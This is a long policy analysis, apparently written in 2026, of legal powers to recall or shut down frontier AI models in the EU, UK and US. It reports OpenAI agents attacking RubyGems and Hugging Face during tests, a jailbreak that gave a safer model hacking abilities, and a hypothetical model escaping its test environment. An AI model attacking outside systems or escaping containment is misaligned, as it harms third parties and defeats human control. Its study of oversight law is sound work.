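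In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that added rules for general-purpose AI and left much of the detail to later Commission measures. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. MEPs wanted developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks before release. Neither position would have let the Commission recall a model.

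The two institutions then negotiated in private. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, after a final session that began on the 6th. Officials spent the following weeks turning the deal into legal text. The version that national ambassadors approved on 2 February 2024 contained the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

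The clause therefore entered the Act between June 2023 and early February 2024. The exact day is hard to establish because the negotiators worked from unpublished drafts, although journalists obtained some of them. One journalist put the nearly final text online on 22 January, so the public had about seven weeks to read it before Parliament voted.

Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the recall power separately, so an MEP who disliked it could oppose it only by voting against the whole Act. Two parliamentary committees approved the agreed text by 71 votes to 8, and the full Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

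These votes are still fairly good evidence of consent to the Act as a whole, because Europeans had argued publicly for a year about whether to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT. But the argument over general-purpose models was mainly about what developers should have to do, and the most heated dispute in the final session was over police use of facial recognition. Hardly anyone seems to have asked who could take a model off the market or on what evidence.

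MEPs did not vote on the interim measures. According to *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025), national officials were due to discuss the planned procedures in December 2025. The Commission later held a public consultation on a draft, and a committee of national officials gave a favourable opinion before the Commission adopted the final text. Parliament could have complained that the Commission was exceeding its authority, but could not have vetoed the regulation.

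Elected representatives also have little say after the power is used. When the Commission acts on an alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office must inform the AI Board of the measures. Parliament can question the responsible commissioner and pass critical resolutions, but it cannot end a recall without new legislation, which normally only the Commission can propose.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

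The AI Office began by requesting information from companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In another group, on safety, the Office asked leading developers how they protected their models, used outside testers and monitored models after release.

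The AI Act states that the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq accordingly calls the requests legally binding. They were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU competition law a "simple" request creates no duty to reply, but the AI Act makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. No court has ruled on whether the requests are binding, and none may need to, because every company answered the safety questions.

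The Commission's language became tougher in September. On the 11th, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Researchers had revealed the same day that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software-sharing service. The Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required.

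The Commission called that report mandatory, which commits it to the view that the Act covers models in testing. If it tried to fine OpenAI over the omission, the company could contest that view, and a court would finally settle it. The timing would also complicate a fine, because the attack took place before the Commission could impose fines. Officials could argue that a failure to report continues until the report arrives.

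On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Which models were involved matters legally because, if a model that misbehaved in a test was already on sale in the EU, the Commission can use Article 93 without settling whether the Act covers testing.

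The power to recall a model is of limited use if the Commission learns of dangers from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports from AI companies but did not have the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

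The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, and Benifei has called for more money, technical expertise and political backing. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the meantime, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA could test Mythos only after months of negotiation, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad (Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*). Article 92 allows the Commission to demand access to a model, but an American company that complied could be breaking US export rules.

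Politics may restrain the Commission as much as law does. Most of the developers it supervises are American, and the Trump administration already resents European regulation of American technology companies. Virkkunen is responsible for Europe's "tech sovereignty" as well as for enforcing the Act, so a recall could look like protectionism even if the danger were real. But the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under its digital markets law, which suggests it will act against a large American company once it is sure of its case.

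Asked what might follow the November questions, Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations. Those questions were still the latest enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November. No evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine had become public by the start of December.

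## The United Kingdom's delayed bill and the last-resort shutdown amendment

Britain's Labour Party promised in its June 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election three weeks later, and on 17 July the King told Parliament that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That wording committed ministers to very little, and none of the roughly 40 bills they announced that day was an AI bill.

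By the autumn of 2026, the European Commission already had the power to restrict or recall a model, but British ministers had still not introduced the promised law. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill that was going through Parliament to add a power to shut down data centres. The government replied that, even without the amendment, the bill would let it order a company to stop using a dangerous model. Ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

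### Two years of delay

The British government originally planned only to make AI developers' voluntary agreements binding, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would do so within about a year. The government's AI Safety Institute was already testing frontier models by agreement with their developers. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

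If Kyle had put the Seoul promise into law, developers would sometimes have been legally required to stop. But ministers never published a draft, so nobody can tell whether the law would also have let officials order them to stop.

The first delay became public in February 2025. Labour sources told the Guardian that a bill once due before Christmas would not appear before the summer, because ministers wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared driving AI companies away. The government said officially that it was still refining its proposals.

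In June 2025 Kyle dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also deal with copyright, and put the legislation off until the next session of Parliament. Liz Kendall replaced him that September. Her department usually told MPs that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That works for a medical device or a hiring tool, which already has an obvious regulator, but it works badly for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack, because no British regulator is responsible for the model itself.

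The next session began in May 2026, but the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. By October the department that had made the promise no longer existed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

By then, ministers had given at least three reasons for waiting: the details, the need to cover copyright, and the adequacy of existing regulators. It is hard to say what would have persuaded them to go ahead.

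### What Sobel proposed

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy and water, and to extend them to larger data centres. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise medium and large centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that a company runs for itself, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

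Sobel drafted his amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and it was public by May 2026. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative (including George Freeman, a former science minister), one Plaid Cymru and one independent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the full text.

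The new clause would have let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that there was an "AI security or operational emergency". This meant that the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, whether or not the AI system was acting on its own, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

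The clause defined a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of the following:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The amendment would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure communication channels for the minister's use, and hold regular emergency drills. California's SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability, but not drills. After a shutdown, an operator could have reopened only once it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

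Within seven days of giving a direction, the Secretary of State would have had to send Parliament a report giving the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament could not have ended the shutdown by voting against it, and the clause set no time limit.

### Gaps in the drafting

The amendment would only have allowed ministers to write regulations creating a shutdown power, under a clause of the bill that lets them update the cybersecurity rules. A government that disliked the idea could have accepted the amendment and never written the regulations.

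Sobel described the power more broadly than he had drafted it. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him telling MPs on 2 June that the government could pull the plug when there was enough evidence that things would go wrong, and that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. But the text required a compromise to have already occurred. It also required the AI system to be "used or deployed", which meant that it was accessible to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to the providers of essential services.

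A model still in training, or one that only its developer's staff could use, would not meet that condition. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July, a month after MPs debated the amendment. Sobel cited the attack in PoliticsHome as a reason for the House of Lords to take up his proposal. But his clause would probably not have covered such an attack, even one launched from a British data centre, unless the model was also available to people or essential services in Britain.

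The penalties had a gap like the one in Canada's AIDA. Failing to install the equipment or hold the drills would have been a criminal offence, but ignoring the shutdown direction would have been an offence only if ministers had made it one in the regulations. The regulations could also have let ministers close the premises or turn systems off themselves if they suspected an offence.

Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for the amendment, told the Commons that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to go to the High Court. The amendment's text provided that right for enforcement measures, such as closing the premises, but did not mention it for the original direction. An operator could still have sought judicial review, in which judges decide whether a minister acted lawfully. The clause would have given the High Court wider powers, allowing it to confirm, change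 or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

Most of these faults would have been easy to correct. A government that supported the aim could have proposed its own version, as ministers often do with backbench amendments.

### The debate on 16 June

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, alongside more than twenty other proposed changes to the bill. Ward made the fullest case for it (Hansard, 2026). She argued that Anthropic's Mythos model had already exposed previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that people must be able to switch such systems off. A third Labour MP, from an area where a 2020 cyberattack on the council had cost more than £10 million, spoke briefly in support of last-resort powers over data centres.

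Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister handling the bill, said he recognised their concerns. He added that the bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated bodies on national security grounds, and that a direction could require a body to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss how data centres, AI development and networks fitted together. Hansard records no reply to this request, only a reply to another MP who then asked about a different subject.

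The Commons never voted on the shutdown amendment. The government defeated the three other amendments that went to a vote, including a proposed register of hostile states that fell by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The whole bill then passed without a recorded vote. The House had time to vote on the shutdown amendment, as an opposition speaker remarked that three hours set aside for the bill still remained.

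MPs debated the proposal in public with its full text available, but only for part of one afternoon and about a month after it became public. No committee took evidence on it. The proposal received more attention than Congress gave the emergency clause in the 2015 electricity law, but much less than California gave SB 1047.

### The government's own directions

Narayan was relying on clause 43 of the bill, under which the Secretary of State could direct a regulated body if a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. This trigger is better than Sobel's in one respect, because ministers would not have to wait for the damage to begin. The bill as introduced also had a clear penalty, a fine of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

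The drawback is that the directions would not cover a developer merely because it trained models, though they might cover one that also sold cloud computing. They could require a power company, a hospital trust or a data centre operator to disconnect a model.

The trigger would also be a problem, because a training run that works as planned does not compromise the data centre's systems. The minister would need evidence that the model might take control of the machines, or that thieves might break in and copy it. A direction to the data centre would be hard to justify if the minister feared only what people could do with the finished model.

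It is also uncertain how much of these directions Parliament would see. In committee on 10 February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether somebody in Parliament could scrutinise even those that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, after the committee had received a letter, Spencer raised the exchange again on a point of order (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

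In the Lords, the government sought further powers. A list of amendments that UK Parliament published on 26 August includes government changes to clause 43 and a new kind of direction concerning suppliers. Mondaq counts 64 government amendments and quotes Lord Holmes's warning that companies might have to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. MPs had not seen these additions when they passed the bill in June and could vote on them only when it returned from the Lords.

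### Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including prohibiting specified activities and taking property with or without compensation. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act.

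The 2004 Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. The Act lists what counts as damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services.

The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be proportionate, and they must be urgently needed to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay.

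Parliament has to approve the regulations quickly. If ministers made them on the first of a month and laid them before Parliament on the second, the regulations would lapse at the end of the eighth unless both Houses had approved them, and at the end of the thirtieth in any case. If Parliament was away, it would have to return within days. The government can make new regulations when the old ones expire, but both Houses must approve those too.

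The power therefore ends if legislators do nothing, as in Bruce Ackerman's scheme, but unlike in his scheme, the required majority never rises. A British government usually controls the Commons, so the harder vote would probably be in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers could end the emergency by refusing approval.

| | Sobel's amendment | Directions under the cyber bill | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
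|---|---|---|---|
| When ministers could use it | After writing regulations | Once the bill is law and clause 43 is in force | Now |
| Trigger | An AI system in use has compromised important computer systems and poses a catastrophic risk | An actual or threatened compromise of a regulated body's systems creates a national security risk | An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur |
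| Who could receive orders | Data centre operators | Regulated bodies, including larger data centres | Anyone in the area covered |
| Parliament's role | A report within seven days, then a debate | Some scrutiny, even of redacted directions, according to the minister | Both Houses must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations |

### Could ministers stop a training run in Britain?

In a hypothetical case, a company is two months from finishing training a model in a data centre in northern England. Tests suggest the unfinished model could help people disable the electricity grid. The company refuses to pause, and ministers turn to the 2004 Act.

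Ministers would first need an emergency. They would rely on damage to the electricity supply, which the definition counts as damage to human welfare. The national security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, and nobody has planned an attack, so it would not apply.

The difficult point is timing. Government lawyers would argue that the training run is itself the "situation" that threatens the damage, so the emergency already exists even if a blackout is months away. The developer would answer that an unfinished model on a secure server threatens nobody, and that an emergency would begin only if someone released or stole it. The Act's wording gives the government a reasonable argument, but judges would probably want more evidence than one disputed test. The government's case would be much stronger if the model had already broken out of its test environment, or if foreign hackers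 were inside the data centre.

Ministers would next have to show that regulations were necessary and urgent. The company could argue that the remaining two months gave Parliament time to pass an ordinary law. That is a serious argument in Britain because Parliament can pass a law in a single day. It did so on Saturday 12 April 2025, when MPs and peers returned from their Easter break and passed a law that let ministers take control of a steelworks to keep its blast furnaces burning.

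If ministers cleared those hurdles, the regulations could prohibit the training and let officials take possession of the data centre. Taking possession might matter more than punishment, because an offence under the regulations can carry at most three months in prison. Blocking the training run for six months would take at least six sets of regulations. The company could challenge them in court throughout, since judges can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights law.

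So the 2004 Act could probably stop a run that had already gone badly wrong, but it is a much less certain basis for stopping one as a precaution, which is what supporters of an AI law mainly want.

British emergency powers would have limited reach, because American companies do most frontier training in the United States. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its staff can direct work on computers abroad. Emergency regulations could arguably forbid people in Britain from continuing a particular training run, wherever the computers were, though colleagues in California could presumably take it over. Sobel's amendment, which focused on data centres, could not have imposed such a ban.

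### Reasons for waiting, and the replies

In September 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a similar shutdown power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)).

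That is a good argument against cutting off British users and against relying on an EU recall. It is less convincing when an attack is running on machines in Britain, because switching them off would stop at least that part of the attack. Critics quoted by ITPro welcomed efforts to protect national security but thought British companies also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

Ministers have also cited growth as a reason for caution. They want companies to build data centres in Britain, and investors may worry that a minister could close one. Ward replied that the equipment would cost very little compared with a major cyberattack. She gave no figure for the equipment, but another MP in the debate put the damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Investors would probably care less about the equipment than about how easily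 a minister could use the power. A precise trigger and guaranteed compensation would reassure them more than a promise of restraint.

The wish to stay aligned with the United States made more sense in February 2025 than it did by the summer of 2026. Ward told MPs that in June 2026 the Trump administration had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models to the United States. In July, members of Congress introduced their own shutdown bill, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Regulating American companies might still annoy Washington, but Britain could no longer assume that Washington opposed every control on frontier models.

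Uncertainty is the best reason for delay. AI changes quickly, and legislators who define the danger too early may define it wrongly. Supporters of Sobel's amendment, for example, were worried about superintelligence, but its wording left out models in training. Ward answered that waiting also causes problems. She cited the government's plan to ban under-16s from social media, which had proved complicated because Parliament was acting more than a decade late.

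Without rushing a law through, ministers could have published a draft bill and asked for comments, which would have exposed errors like Sobel's before anyone had to vote. More than two years after the King's Speech, they had not published one.

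## How the US government used existing powers on AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used existing laws against one American AI developer, Anthropic. In February the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on its Claude models that officials thought were too strict. When the company refused, the department excluded it from defence work as a security risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose limits officials thought were too easy to get around. The company took both models offline for everyone.

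### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill with little or no human control. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do.

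The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

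Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that the department would designate the company, and that no military contractor could do business with it. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether that law can override a supplier's terms of use.

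On 2 March, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation after the fact. He was also the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude suppliers from sensitive purchases of information technology. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from January 2011, and section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of December 2018. Section 3252 applies when there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 refers to "any person", including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

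On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the challenged measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had not given it a chance to respond first. She also found that section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

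The department's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of a military operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the department was running it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the department and its contractors test each version before using it.

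Anthropic lost one claim in California. It argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not proved this.

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the word "manipulate" to cover Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, whether or not the company meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that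 enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. For now, defence contractors must still keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department, but they can use them elsewhere. The appeals court's ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying the products.

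### Who should control a military model

The government argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the armed forces fight, without asking a supplier's permission. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But it does not justify requiring companies that sell to the department to stop using Claude in unrelated work, as Hegseth's post demanded.

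Critics worry most that the appeals court's reading could be applied to other AI developers. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the department could exclude any developer whose safeguards got in its way. Developers might weaken their safeguards in advance to avoid this. A defender of the ruling could answer that exclusion only costs a company government business, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

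The case also showed a practical limit on shutdown requirements like SB 1047's, which covered only copies under the developer's control. Anthropic does not control the copies of Claude on the Defense Department's systems, so only the department or its contractors could shut those down.

### The June order

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered people inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The two models use the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public.

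Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because, according to Tech Policy Press, it could not reliably check its users' nationality. This was far faster than an ordinary recall by the European Commission.

Officials acted because a company they trusted had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Mythos is skilled at exploiting software flaws, so the danger was that anyone with an account could use Fable for hacking. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

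In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected organisations in the United States. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable had been unavailable for about 18 days.

The Commerce Department ended the order in exchange for commitments from Anthropic. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look harder for security risks, report malicious use of its models and work with the government on security for future releases. The department had thus used an order about two models to obtain commitments about models not yet released. It reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

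### How a letter can require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. But it can also use a private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China.

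The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited section 4817 of Title 50, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Under that section, officials from several departments identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment. The Commerce Department can then impose interim controls by informing a company directly.

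If a company in California shows controlled technical information to a French engineer in its own office, export rules treat this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". This is how the order could cover Anthropic's staff. The ordinary rule does not count permanent residents as foreign, but Anthropic described an order covering any foreign national.

It is less clear whether letting someone use a chatbot counts as exporting it. The customer receives answers, but the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the answers are released to the user but the model is not. The letter controlled the models and did not identify any answers that contained controlled technology. The department has also said that being able to obtain controlled technology does not by itself count as a release of it.

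As the essay suggests, the department could instead have put the models on its published control list. The Biden administration took a similar approach in January 2025 with a rule controlling exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Listing the models might still not have settled whether a foreigner who chats with a model on an American server has received an export.

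In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, if a jailbreak might give foreigners a powerful hacking tool, officials can reasonably stop access first and resolve the technical argument later. The case for acting quickly is persuasive, but the reading of "export" is weaker, and the argument does not explain why similar flaws in other companies' models needed no order.

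### Why Anthropic had little to take to court

Anthropic won in California partly because the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside a decision that officials have not properly justified. Lin could therefore examine the government's thin record and compare the official reasons with what officials had said at the time. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review and from the usual rules on public notice and comment.

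A developer can still challenge an order by claiming that it violates the Constitution or that officials acted completely outside their powers. Anthropic could have tried the second claim if, for example, the Commerce Department had skipped section 4817's process for identifying technologies. But judges accept that claim only in extreme cases, and winning would have taken much longer than 18 days, so negotiating was the quicker way to get the models back online.

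The two episodes compare as follows on the six parts of an emergency power:

| | Supply-chain exclusion, March | Export-control letter, June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate the department's technology | An export of technology that officials consider essential to national security |
| Who decides | The Defense Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| What officials can order | Exclusion of a supplier from sensitive purchases, including as a subcontractor | A licence requirement for exports, including releases to foreigners in the United States |
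| Time limit on the order | None | None |
| Review | A court can examine the reasons and the evidence | A court can hear little beyond constitutional claims |
| Penalty | Mainly lost business | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation; civil fines of twice the transaction's value or more |

The export power comes closer than IEEPA to covering the hypothetical training run in Texas. Officials could forbid the developer to share the unfinished model's technology with foreign staff, which might badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers. But its American employees could continue training the model, and officials would still have to show that the restriction was about exports.

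### What Congress had in mind

Congress passed the export law in August 2018, in the same defence act that renewed the Defense Production Act. The House approved the whole act 359 to 54 and the Senate 87 to 10, so the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of export controls. Legislators intended the law to cover new technologies, and that November the Commerce Department named AI as one it might control. But they were worried about rivals such as China acquiring American technology, and were not debating whether officials should be able to take a product away from American customers because its safeguards had failed.

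The supply-chain laws have less to do with frontier AI development. A 2010 Senate report, which Judge Lin quotes, shows that legislators were concerned about counterfeit parts and malicious code. As a safeguard, section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Secretary Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures, which was one of Lin's reasons for ruling against him.

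If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, that bill's exclusivity clause will affect whether officials can go on using older laws in this way.

### The voluntary steps

Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to advanced models before releasing them widely. Developers can legally decline, but they had a strong reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department had just shown that it could effectively take a model offline with a letter.

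That month the White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such arrangements should not become the long-term default. Industry observers asked how officials were choosing which organisations to trust.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is not legally binding and gives officials no new power to stop a model. If a company dismissed its auditor and released a dangerous model, the government would have to rely on export controls or another existing statute.

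## The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the government emergency powers specific to AI, so it would no longer have to rely on older statutes. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system after certain kinds of incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model because of what it might do, before anything has gone wrong. At the start of December, neither bill had left committee.

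### Who would have to build a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in other American bills, but the two thresholds will diverge as cloud prices change. If prices halve, $100 million will buy twice as much training, and a developer could build a more powerful model without reaching the Act's threshold.

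The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to each model separately, a new model would be exempt at first because it had earned nothing the year before. The drafters presumably meant all of a company's large systems together. A company that only publishes models for download might also be exempt, since a download is not obviously a hosted service.

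Homeland Security could correct both problems, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology. They would also let officials change, without asking Congress, which companies they could shut down.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

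The binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but the department has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore have to build a kill switch before the government has published its standards for one.

### An incident that "has occurred"

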